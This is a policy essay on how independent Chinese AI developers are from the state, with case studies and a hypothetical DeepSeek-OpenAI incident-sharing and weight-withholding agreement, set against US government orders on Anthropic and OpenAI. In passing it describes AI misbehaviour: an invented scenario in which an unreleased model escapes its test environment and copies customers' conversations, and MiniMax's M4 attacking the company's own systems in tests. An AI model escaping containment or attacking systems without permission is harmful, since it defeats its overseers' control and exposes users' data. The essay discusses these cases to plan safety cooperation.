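The legal scholars Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that who owns a company is a poor guide for choosing between these views. They think the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies than its shareholdings suggest, and more control over private ones. Large, successful companies of both kinds tend to dominate their markets, receive subsidies, have close ties to officials and carry out state policy.

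State-owned companies pay the government low dividends and sometimes refuse to carry out its policies, most notably on real estate, according to Borkson's write-up of a lecture by Milhaupt. State ownership therefore doesn't guarantee control, and by the same argument, the state's tiny share of the votes in DeepSeek is a poor measure of how much officials can influence the company.

Milhaupt and Zheng also argue that companies and the state influence each other. They explain Chinese capitalism mainly by "capture of the state", meaning that successful companies win favours from officials and help shape policy. A developer that follows a policy may therefore have lobbied for it. For example, the commerce ministry consulted major companies before it published its export-control draft, and the resulting draft was lenient on hosted services and open weights.

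Milhaupt and Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin later found that the Party and state had tried harder to control private companies, which in some ways blurred the line between private and state-owned firms, according to *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private?* from CSIS, an American think tank. Other researchers have disputed that the two kinds of company are so alike. Ownership still matters in either case, because managers at state-owned China Mobile would find it much harder than DeepSeek's founder to refuse a ministry.

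Foreign governments have been less willing to make these distinctions. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai describe in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* how lawmakers and regulators abroad acted against Chinese businesses as well as complaining to the Chinese government. In three years, the European Commission went from describing Chinese companies' activities as mutually beneficial to seeing them as a major security liability. A developer could be quite independent of the state and still struggle to convince anyone abroad that it was.

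### When the company and the state want the same thing

A company's conduct is weak evidence of who made a decision if the company and the state wanted the same result. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to decide for itself or follow state instructions. Officials favour open weights, and the developer publishes some. If an independent developer would do this 90 percent of the time and an obedient one 95 percent, the observer's estimate of the chance that this developer is obedient should rise only from 50 to about 51 percent.

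Suppose officials have told a developer to keep a model's weights private. An independent developer might publish them anyway 60 percent of the time, and an obedient one 5 percent. If we initially thought the developer was equally likely to be either, publication would raise the chance that it is independent from 50 percent to about 92 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer's behavior in one real disagreement with officials would be better evidence of whether it is independent than dozens of releases that everyone was happy with.

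The three views also lead to different predictions.

| Situation | Companies carry out policy | Commercial companies obey regulation | Companies act freely until the state takes an interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials have no settled position | Wait or ask | Do what pays | Do what they like |
| Officials are unhappy, but no rule forbids it | Stop | Carry on if it pays | Stop once officials object |
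| A binding rule costs the company money | Comply | Comply, and lobby to change the rule | Comply |

The most useful cases would be those where officials are unhappy but have no rule to enforce, though these are also the hardest for outsiders to see.

### Zhipu in Seoul

Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments seven months before any Chinese pledge existed, while DeepSeek and Alibaba waited for the Chinese one. This is some evidence that Zhipu does not only carry out policy, since a company that did would probably have waited too.

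Zhipu's signature is weaker evidence that the company would act against the government's wishes, since officials probably tolerated it. Zhipu also had something to gain, because an international safety promise could reassure foreign customers and investors while requiring little of the company. The best evidence would be a record of whether Zhipu consulted a ministry before signing. It would also help to know whether any other company the organisers approached had asked officials for permission and been refused.

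### What Tang Jie said about self-improving AI

In autumn 2026, Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, spoke publicly about a more sensitive subject, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He said it would require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe, Thorbecke reported on 1 December. Li (2026) writes in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang considered it a critical path to AGI that also created new risks for human oversight.

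A few weeks earlier, the Chinese foreign ministry had reacted angrily to an American proposal on the same problem. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would need China's cooperation. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies and still supported export controls on advanced chips, according to *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026). *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on 14 September.

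Tang's remarks are compatible with his government's position, because the ministry had objected to Amodei's terms, not to cooperation on AI safety. That same month, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covered recursive self-improvement among other risks. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. Thorbecke reports that Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, also said no company, industry or country could deal with AI safety alone.

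Tang also had commercial reasons to talk about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan in September and planned to spend 60 percent of it on this work, according to ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). That month Tang announced that a small version of the process already worked. He said that in two weeks a GLM model had roughly tripled the throughput of the computer system that runs it. He also said that people still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change, and that full self-improvement was a long way off.

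A founder who is spending that much on a risky technology benefits from sounding responsible about it. Tang's statement didn't commit Zhipu to slow down, share its results or let anyone inspect its work. Supporting a pause that the foreign ministry opposed would have been much better evidence of independence, particularly if the pause delayed Zhipu's own project.

Tang's remarks in July are a better test of whether companies depart from official policy. He argued that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers while officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to China's best models, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). Zhipu had attended the commerce ministry's meetings on those limits weeks before. Tang was therefore publicly taking a side on a question his regulators had not settled.

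This is probably the closest any of these companies came to public disagreement with officials. The position was still fairly safe, because openness had been part of Chinese AI policy for years, and Xi Jinping endorsed it again five days after Popa's report. Zhipu also had an obvious commercial interest in keeping its foreign users. The episode suggests that a prominent founder can lobby in public while a policy is undecided, but it isn't evidence that he could keep objecting after a decision. In August, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, so whatever the reason, Tang's enthusiasm for openness had limits too.

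### Open weights while officials discussed limits

Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that in early July some policy analysts thought the rules on open models might be about to change. Chinese developers kept publishing weights. This is not strong evidence of independence, because the talks were about possible future limits and officials had not yet asked developers to stop.

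The companies had good business reasons to continue their open releases. Webster points out that these releases help start-ups attract investors and talented staff. They also help companies cope with the chip shortage, because a company without enough chips to both serve customers and train its next model can let others run the current one on their own machines. Commercial motives are enough to explain the releases as long as officials didn't object.

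Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro better illustrates how a company combines these considerations. Moonshot announced the model on 24 October, eight days after the commerce ministry published its export-control draft, and planned to release the weights by 4 November. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the tasks used in later training. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

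Moonshot almost certainly made that decision before the draft came out. A developer has to choose its training data before it trains the model, and eight days would not have been enough to train a model with about three trillion parameters. The published draft therefore almost certainly didn't cause the change. Private advice could have, because officials had been discussing these risks with leading companies since June. Moonshot isn't among the three companies that Reuters named as taking part, but the list was incomplete.

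The change was also limited. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own cyber test, higher than its predecessor but below the 90.5 percent scored by a similar version without the precautions. Moonshot gave up some cyber ability while keeping the general coding skills that customers pay for. A commercial company might make that compromise because it was worried about misuse or because it expected officials to restrict dangerous models.

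Dated records from the start of training would help distinguish between these explanations. The decision to filter the data was probably Moonshot's own if its staff proposed it because of their own test results, before anyone at the company had spoken to officials about cyber risks. It probably wasn't if the filtering began immediately after a call from a ministry.

### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax released M4 on 3 December 2026. The company says the model has 2.74 trillion parameters, is the most intelligent it has trained, and makes full use of Chinese chips, including Huawei's. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and said it would provide them separately to a small number of "compliant domestic research institutions", in the words of Global Times.

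The restrictions followed worrying results in MiniMax's own tests of M4's codebreaking and hacking skills. Ma reports that the model also found serious flaws in widely used software, and that its attacks on MiniMax's systems led the company to strengthen its defences. After seeing those attacks, the company's engineers didn't need a ministry to tell them that releasing all the model's abilities might be a bad idea.

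In Ma's article, Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, calls the recent restrictions by Chinese companies "self-initiated". This description deserves some caution because the article appeared in a state-run newspaper that was also criticising Amodei's position on a pause and had a political reason to present Chinese companies as responsible on their own initiative. Liu may well be right, but he doesn't explain how he knows who initiated the restrictions.

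MiniMax's earlier conduct somewhat supports the idea that it made its own choice. On 20 November it published papers and code on attacks that an internal model had helped to find, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). The attacks affected experimental schemes and old competition entries rather than the main standards that protect the internet. Anyone abroad could read the papers, so publishing them two weeks before M4 would have been strange if officials had already ordered MiniMax to keep all its codebreaking work inside China.

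But publishing a few results is much less risky than releasing a model that can find new ones. MiniMax could have drawn that distinction itself, or officials could have noticed the November papers and asked it to be more careful with the model. The order of events fits either explanation.

The strangest part of MiniMax's decision is that it limits access to domestic institutions. The risk of misuse is a good reason to restrict a dangerous capability to vetted users, but a less obvious reason to exclude every foreign university, including those that could use the model to repair software that Chinese companies also depend on.

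MiniMax has treated foreigners differently before, but for another reason. It withheld the weights of its H3 model in some regions while offering the hosted service worldwide, and said it could still enforce safeguards and local laws on its own servers. That reasoning would also allow a vetted laboratory in Singapore to use M4's restricted capabilities through a hosted service, so it doesn't explain the restriction on M4.

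Export controls better explain why MiniMax kept the sensitive capabilities in China, though not perfectly. M4 is large enough to need a licence under the October draft, and its skills could fall under the entries on software vulnerabilities and malicious code. By keeping those capabilities in China, MiniMax could avoid working out which of these rules applied. But the draft was not yet in force and exempted hosted services from licensing, so MiniMax seems to have gone further than the published text would have required.

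MiniMax may have been following the direction of official thinking instead, because legal experts and then officials had been discussing limits on foreign access since May. Its founder had also met China's premier, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*. There is no sign that they discussed model releases, but a founder with such access can probably find out what officials want without waiting for a regulation.

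Commercial interest is a reasonable explanation for keeping parts of a model closed. When MiniMax kept the weights of its M2.7 model closed at launch in March, CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* attributed this to pressure to earn money, since free models undercut the company's paid service. MiniMax had an adjusted loss of 1.92 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 539 million, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

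This motive doesn't explain the domestic limit very well. A company that wanted to earn as much as possible from M4's rarest skills would sell them to security firms and banks around the world, rather than to a few Chinese research institutions. MiniMax could still gain indirectly, because announcing that a model is too powerful to release in full is good publicity. It needed some after the poor reception of M3 and its prices six months earlier, which TMTPost's *M4给MiniMax续命* describes. The planned listing also gives MiniMax a financial reason to please officials, as DeepSeek's does, which makes commercial interest and official influence almost the same explanation.

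American companies did something similar in the same week. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that the US National Security Agency had asked them to pause their research on cryptography. The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to their models, according to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by a cryptographer who opposes such limits. MiniMax had released its restricted model two days before that announcement, so it wasn't copying the American companies. The agency's request also shows that governments other than China's put pressure on developers. Newspapers reported that request within days, but a Chinese request to MiniMax might never become public.

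MiniMax probably chose to hold back M4's dangerous capabilities because of what it saw in its tests, and then gave only Chinese institutions access to them because it expected officials to prefer that. This judgement rests on fairly thin evidence, and a single leaked message from a ministry could overturn it.

Knowing who decides whether an institution is "compliant" would help settle the question. MiniMax has more control if it uses its own list of requirements than if a ministry supplies the names. The price also matters, because free access would make a commercial motive less likely. MiniMax's records should also show whether it planned the domestic limit before anyone discussed M4 with officials.

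The final version of the export-control catalogue could provide a good test of why MiniMax limits foreigners' access, without relying on leaks. If the ministry removes the entries on malicious code and software vulnerabilities, and MiniMax then opens the restricted capabilities to vetted foreigners, export control was probably the reason. If MiniMax keeps foreigners out after officials have publicly said they don't object, the company's own caution becomes a much better explanation.

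## Could a Chinese company make a frontier-model agreement on its own?

A Chinese developer could probably sign an agreement with an American one and keep a model's weights private without asking officials first. But it would need their consent to send some kinds of incident reports abroad. A foreign partner could also hardly tell whether the developer had paused training. American developers depend on their government too. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. In September, customers sued four American companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

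### What an agreement would require

| Act | Can a Chinese company do it alone? | How could a foreign partner check? |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Yes online, but leading staff need consent to travel | The partner is at the meeting |
| Signing | Probably, though officials could later tell it to withdraw | The signature is public, but official advice behind it is not |
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes, though officials could ask for changes | Read it and keep a dated copy |
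| Sharing incident reports | Only in part, since some details need consent and others cannot legally go abroad | Compare reports with leaks and outside tests, which will miss many incidents |
| Admitting outside testers | Yes through a hosted service, but sending weights abroad may need registration or a licence | See the results directly, then confirm that the tested model is the released one |
| Withholding weights | Yes, though officials could overrule it | Watch the download sites, which will not reveal a private transfer |
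| Pausing training | Yes in law, though officials could press it to resume | Inspect chip, power and staff records, which few companies would allow |

Chinese companies have already done the easy parts, which are holding meetings, signing commitments and publishing a framework. No known Chinese rule requires a company to get approval before making a voluntary safety promise. But officials could privately tell a signer to stop cooperating, and the foreign partner might know only that its emails were going unanswered.

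Outside testing has become a more realistic option. According to Thorbecke, DeepSeek brought in outside evaluators to test whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. A foreign tester could use a private programming interface with the filters switched off, so the weights could stay in China during testing. The tester would also need a way to check that DeepSeek later released the same model. DeepSeek could provide a hash of the tested weights, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file is altered. After the release, anyone could calculate the code again and compare.

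A promise to withhold weights is easy to check because breaking it is a public act. But developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The partner would therefore learn of a breach too late to undo it.

A company could break a promise to pause training for months without outsiders noticing. Some of the training may happen outside China. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad were delaying Zhipu's GLM-5.5 in November, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A partner would have to watch data centres in several countries and tell a real pause from a chip shortage, because a company that can't get enough chips could present an unavoidable delay as a safety measure.

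### An invented agreement between DeepSeek and OpenAI

Suppose DeepSeek and OpenAI sign an agreement with two promises. Each company will tell the other within 72 hours if one of its models escapes a test environment or attacks a real system without permission. Neither will publish the weights of a model that, with its safeguards switched off, succeeds in at least half of its attempts at an agreed simulated cyberattack.

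A few months later, an unreleased DeepSeek model escapes through an unknown flaw in a widely used program and copies files from a server that holds customers' conversations. DeepSeek's engineers stop it and start writing a report for OpenAI. The table shows what DeepSeek could send, and what OpenAI could send if one of its own models had done the same.

| Part of the report | DeepSeek to OpenAI | OpenAI to DeepSeek |
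|---|---|---|
| What happened, when, and how staff stopped it | Probably allowed, unless officials consider it secret | Probably allowed, unless it includes classified information |
| Logs with customers' conversations | Restricted, and sometimes subject to an official assessment | Restricted if they contain sensitive personal data in bulk |
| Details of the unknown flaw | Not allowed before the flaw is public, unless OpenAI makes the program | Often allowed as part of responding to an incident |
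| How the model carried out the attack | May need registration or a licence | May need a licence |

The conversations are a problem under Chinese data law. The CAC has to assess any transfer abroad of "important data", meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Since 2024, companies have generally been able to assume that their data isn't "important" unless officials have told them or publicly announced that it is. If an assessment is necessary, it can take 45 working days after the CAC accepts the application, but the agreement allows only three days. DeepSeek would be wise to leave the conversations out, because OpenAI doesn't need them and the CAC has already investigated whether DeepSeek let users' data reach Anthropic.

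The software flaw is harder to leave out because it is the most useful part of the report. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities forbid passing an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker, so DeepSeek could warn the American company that makes the program, but not OpenAI. If the flaw were in DeepSeek's own product, DeepSeek would have to report it to MIIT within two days, and the ministry could know the details before OpenAI knew anything had happened.

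Secrecy law is the least predictable part, because China's state secrets law covers science and technology that affect national security, and a company may not know in advance what officials would treat as secret. An employee who sends a state secret abroad can go to prison. A sensible manager would therefore ask an official before sending anything that might be sensitive, even if no rule clearly required it.

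The explanation of the attack could also count as an export of technology, since the commerce ministry's October list includes AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. After all this, OpenAI might learn only that an unreleased model escaped on Tuesday through a flaw in someone else's software, that staff took nine hours to notice, and that a fix was coming. OpenAI could still use these few details to check its own test environments, and they are much more than Chinese and American developers routinely tell each other now.

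With the roles reversed, OpenAI would have somewhat more freedom. American export rules cover unpublished technical information as well as goods, but the rules on hacking tools make exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. OpenAI would have to withhold anything an American agency had classified or told it in confidence.

The promise about weights needs careful wording. Suppose DeepSeek trains a model whose true success rate in the simulated attack is 60 percent, which is above the limit. If DeepSeek tests it only ten times, there is about a 17 percent chance that the model will succeed fewer than five times, and DeepSeek will then publish it in good faith. With 100 attempts, the chance of this mistake falls below 2 percent. The companies should agree on the number of attempts and on the tools the model gets, since a developer that wanted to publish could give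 it poor ones.

Export law would not be an obstacle to this promise, because nothing leaves either country, but competition law might be. China's Anti-Monopoly Law restricts agreements between competitors to limit new technology or products, although it exempts agreements made for some public-interest purposes. American law is at least as great a concern.

DeepSeek would also give up more than OpenAI, which already keeps the weights of its best models private. DeepSeek attracts many of its users by publishing its weights, so it could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a promise from OpenAI to delay its hosted service when a model passes the same threshold. That delay would be expensive for OpenAI, so its response would be a fairly good test of how much it wanted the agreement.

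Either government might demand a copy of a withheld model. The agreement covers only publication, so it would still allow DeepSeek to give the weights to a state laboratory and OpenAI to give American agencies early access. A stricter agreement would look better but might put both companies in breach as soon as their governments asked for access.

### How free are American companies?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said a demonstration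 it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws that were already known.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after a review.

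An order like this could easily break an agreement. Britain's AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the order would have cut off its British staff too. If Anthropic had promised a Chinese partner the same access, the order would have forced it to break that promise immediately. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

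OpenAI soon changed its plans too, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners instead of the public. It said the government had asked it to do so. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the president's executive order of 2 June explicitly says that it doesn't authorise any. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a strong critic of the president, but OpenAI's own announcement supports the article's main point. The article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but criticises officials for acting in secret and without clear authority from Congress.

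In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) uses the phrase "de facto licensing" and asks whether the government's unpublished framework for new models prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could not let an official Chinese laboratory test an unreleased model, even if it had signed an agreement to do so.

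American companies also face a challenge from their customers. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers say slower progress gives them less for their money, and they want to represent other paying customers across the country.

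*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own. By that reasoning, OpenAI could decide to withhold weights above a threshold but could not promise DeepSeek that it would. The court may well reject the argument, and public statements of support fall far short of a signed contract. But a company's lawyers have to worry about a lawsuit long before it is decided. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI saw no need to wait for one.

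State control might help the Chinese partner defend against a US antitrust suit. When American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, the makers replied that Chinese law had required them to do it. A US appeals court accepted this in 2021 and ordered the case dismissed. DeepSeek could perhaps use the same defence if it had withheld a model on a ministry's orders, but it would have to argue that the decision had not been its own.

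### American restrictions on Zhipu

In January 2025, eight months after signing the Seoul Commitments, Zhipu was added to the US Commerce Department's Entity List along with nine related companies. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company anything that American export rules cover, and officials refuse licences for Zhipu by default. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives a one-sentence reason, that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It does not describe any evidence.

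Zhipu replied that the US decision to add it to the entity list had no factual basis and would not do its business much harm (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*). According to MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), the listing showed that Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government could hurt the company as well as help it.

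The listing does not stop an American company from meeting Zhipu or signing a pledge with it. The company can also receive Zhipu's incident reports, because the rules cover exports. But it would need a licence to send back unpublished technical details that the rules cover, and officials would probably refuse. Information could flow to the American company much more easily than to Zhipu, which would have little reason to continue the exchange for long.

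Getting off the list is also harder than getting on it, because a committee of several government departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Zhipu could publish an excellent safety framework and still stay on the list if one department opposed its removal.

DeepSeek, by contrast, had not been blacklisted as of June 2026. An American government panel had approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The hypothetical agreement therefore depends partly on diplomacy that neither company controls. If the administration blacklisted DeepSeek partway through the agreement, OpenAI would have to stop sending some of its reports.

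The Pentagon also labels Alibaba and Baidu "Chinese military companies", a description both rejected in June (Liu 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*). The label is different from the Entity List, but it would make a public safety partnership awkward for any American company that sells to the Pentagon.

### Courts and open disagreement

Both governments can stop a release, restrict foreigners' access and make a company break a promise at short notice. Both also make informal requests that companies find hard to refuse. They differ most in what a company can do afterwards.

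Anthropic complied with the order but published its objections the day it was issued. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law, and that this order had not met that standard. Altman publicly called the limits on GPT-5.6 "bad news" while following them. The closest Chinese case is Tang Jie's defence of open models, which came before officials had decided anything. Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu have all openly disputed US government decisions, however.

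A foreign partner might not be able to tell when the Chinese government had intervened. When Washington forced Anthropic to cut off access, the public knew within hours what had happened and that Anthropic disagreed. If a ministry told DeepSeek to stop sending incident reports, OpenAI might not know for months whether DeepSeek had no incidents to report, had lost interest, or had been ordered to stop.

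American companies and campaigners can also go to court. Anthropic and the administration have been fighting in federal courts over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the unpublished framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Even foreign-owned companies sometimes win in court. In 2014, a US appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its wind farms.

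Companies in China can sue government agencies, but no AI developer is known to have done so over an instruction about a model. Under Chinese law, decisions in security reviews of foreign investment are final, so Manus and Meta had no obvious way to appeal when officials cancelled their deal.

The American advantage is smaller for export controls, though. The export-control statute exempts agencies' decisions from the usual court review, and Anthropic got its models back by working with officials rather than by winning a case. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the president's June order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid accountability to the courts. Courts therefore help American developers least against the power that officials used on Anthropic. A partner in Beijing would have good reason to question the value of an American promise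 under the same conditions.

### No Chinese company joined the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, companies and governments signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety, at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. No Chinese company signed it, and neither did the Chinese or American government. Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies the next day in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Google and Meta are on neither list.

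Some of the declaration is close to the invented agreement. The signers see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and cases where people lose control of an AI system, including directly between companies, but they promise only to explore whether a mechanism for this would help. Developers do promise to have a way to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". The declaration sets no common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

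It is unclear whether anyone invited a Chinese developer, so the absence of Chinese signatories is weak evidence that Beijing forbids signing. It is weaker still because MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the Seoul Commitments just before an earlier summit in Paris. The declaration's terms would not have been especially difficult for a Chinese company, because signers agree to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities.

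### The arguments for company agreements

Singer made the best-known case for agreements between companies in January 2025. The two governments had agreed on little about frontier AI, but developers in both countries were already making similar promises. He suggested that companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. He thought voluntary promises could set a minimum standard and give officials something to work from later, but did not see them as a replacement for regulation.

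Events since then only modestly support his argument. Two more Chinese companies signed the Seoul Commitments within days, but by the end of 2025 neither they nor Zhipu had published the safety framework that the commitments require. DeepSeek, however, wrote a risk policy without signing the commitments. Developers may learn from each other's documents even when they ignore the deadlines, which would be slower than the process Singer hoped for but still useful.

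Thorbecke asks for less, and thinks appeals to each side's self-interest will work better than a grand accord. Companies and researchers could publish more safety research and share information about risks without a treaty. She also argues that Beijing, which is obsessed with control, has little reason to let AI systems operate unchecked. She was disappointed that the Chinese summary of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Shenzhen contained only one line on AI safety, because the two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI.

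Her last point is persuasive about what Beijing wants inside China but less so about cooperation, because a government can want both to control AI and to keep its failures secret. The practical part of her proposal is stronger. Publishing is often legally easier than private sharing, since American export rules generally don't cover published information and a public report looks less like a secret deal between competitors. If DeepSeek waited until the software flaw in the invented example was fixed and public, it could tell OpenAI and everyone else at the same time. However, OpenAI would get the warning later, and criminals could read the report too.

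John Quelch, the American president of Duke Kunshan University in China, also supports shared work on model testing and ways to report serious incidents. He told the Global Times that this could reduce misunderstandings, Ma reported. He was speaking about the two countries, and his proposal doesn't specify how much of the work companies could do themselves.

### The sceptics

The most serious doubt is about security. If Zhipu helps to modernise China's military, as the US government says, then an American company that tells Zhipu how its own model broke into a network may also be helping that military. Chinese officials have the same worry about American companies. Both sides could reduce the risk by sharing only how they detected and contained an incident, which would limit what attackers could learn much more than what engineers could learn.

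The companies also may not trust each other enough to make an agreement. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, of copying its models' answers on a huge scale. It seems unlikely to send DeepSeek sensitive reports while it is trying to shut down DeepSeek's accounts. According to Ma, Amodei said in December that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. That position leaves room for a deal with Chinese developers, but it would require very rigorous checks on whether they had paused.

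Some Chinese critics think the danger lies in American motives. Liu Wei, the Beijing researcher who called the Chinese companies' restrictions self-initiated, told Ma that Amodei's position turned safety into a tool of rivalry. Lim points out that Beijing wants an equal role when countries set AI standards. An agreement that American companies drafted and then invited Chinese companies to sign could fail for that reason, even if every clause was sensible. The companies would do better to write it together from the start.

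There is also a democratic objection, raised in the antitrust suit. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, says it would be dangerous to leave AI safety to private agreements between powerful, profit-seeking companies. This is a good reason to publish an agreement and let outsiders check it. It is a weaker reason to forbid one, because without an agreement the same companies would make the same decisions separately and with less public information.

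### Would the state's backing make a promise more dependable?

The state could break a company's promise, but it could also keep the promise in place. Singer argues that MIIT's backing gives the AIIA Commitments particular weight in China, where industry projects usually follow government priorities. A ministry could stop a company from giving in to commercial pressure and make its competitors follow the same rule.

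A state rule would help most with open weights, because a single release is enough to give the whole world a dangerous model. Suppose ten Chinese developers each promise to withhold dangerous models, and each promise has a 90 percent chance of holding. If the companies act separately, the chance that all ten promises hold is only about 35 percent (0.9^10). A state rule covering all ten would do better even if it had only a 60 percent chance of lasting.

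Incident reports, by contrast, may be more likely to reach a foreign partner if each company decides for itself. Suppose all ten companies discover the same danger, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of warning the partner. The chance that at least one does is about 97 percent. If a ministry decides for all of them and has a 60 percent chance of approving a warning, the chance falls to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, and real companies influence each other, but an agreement would probably work better with state backing for some promises and without state involvement for others.

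A partner would also need to know which part of the state backed a promise. MIIT's support would not stop the commerce ministry from changing its export rules or the CAC from opening an inquiry into a company's data. If the leadership changed its mind, every company would probably change course together.

The US government would find it harder to offer the same guarantee. According to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models. If OpenAI promised to withhold its weights, the government might be unable to stop another American company from publishing a similar model. Chinese negotiators could fairly point out that an American company's promise binds only that company.

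Both governments could help without taking over the agreement by giving permission in advance. The Chinese authorities could let companies send foreign developers a standard incident report, containing no personal data or undisclosed flaws, without asking each time. The Commerce Department could make a similar exception to its export rules, even for companies on the Entity List. It did something similar in 2020, when it let American companies share some technology with Huawei, which was on the list, so that they could keep working together on international technical standards.
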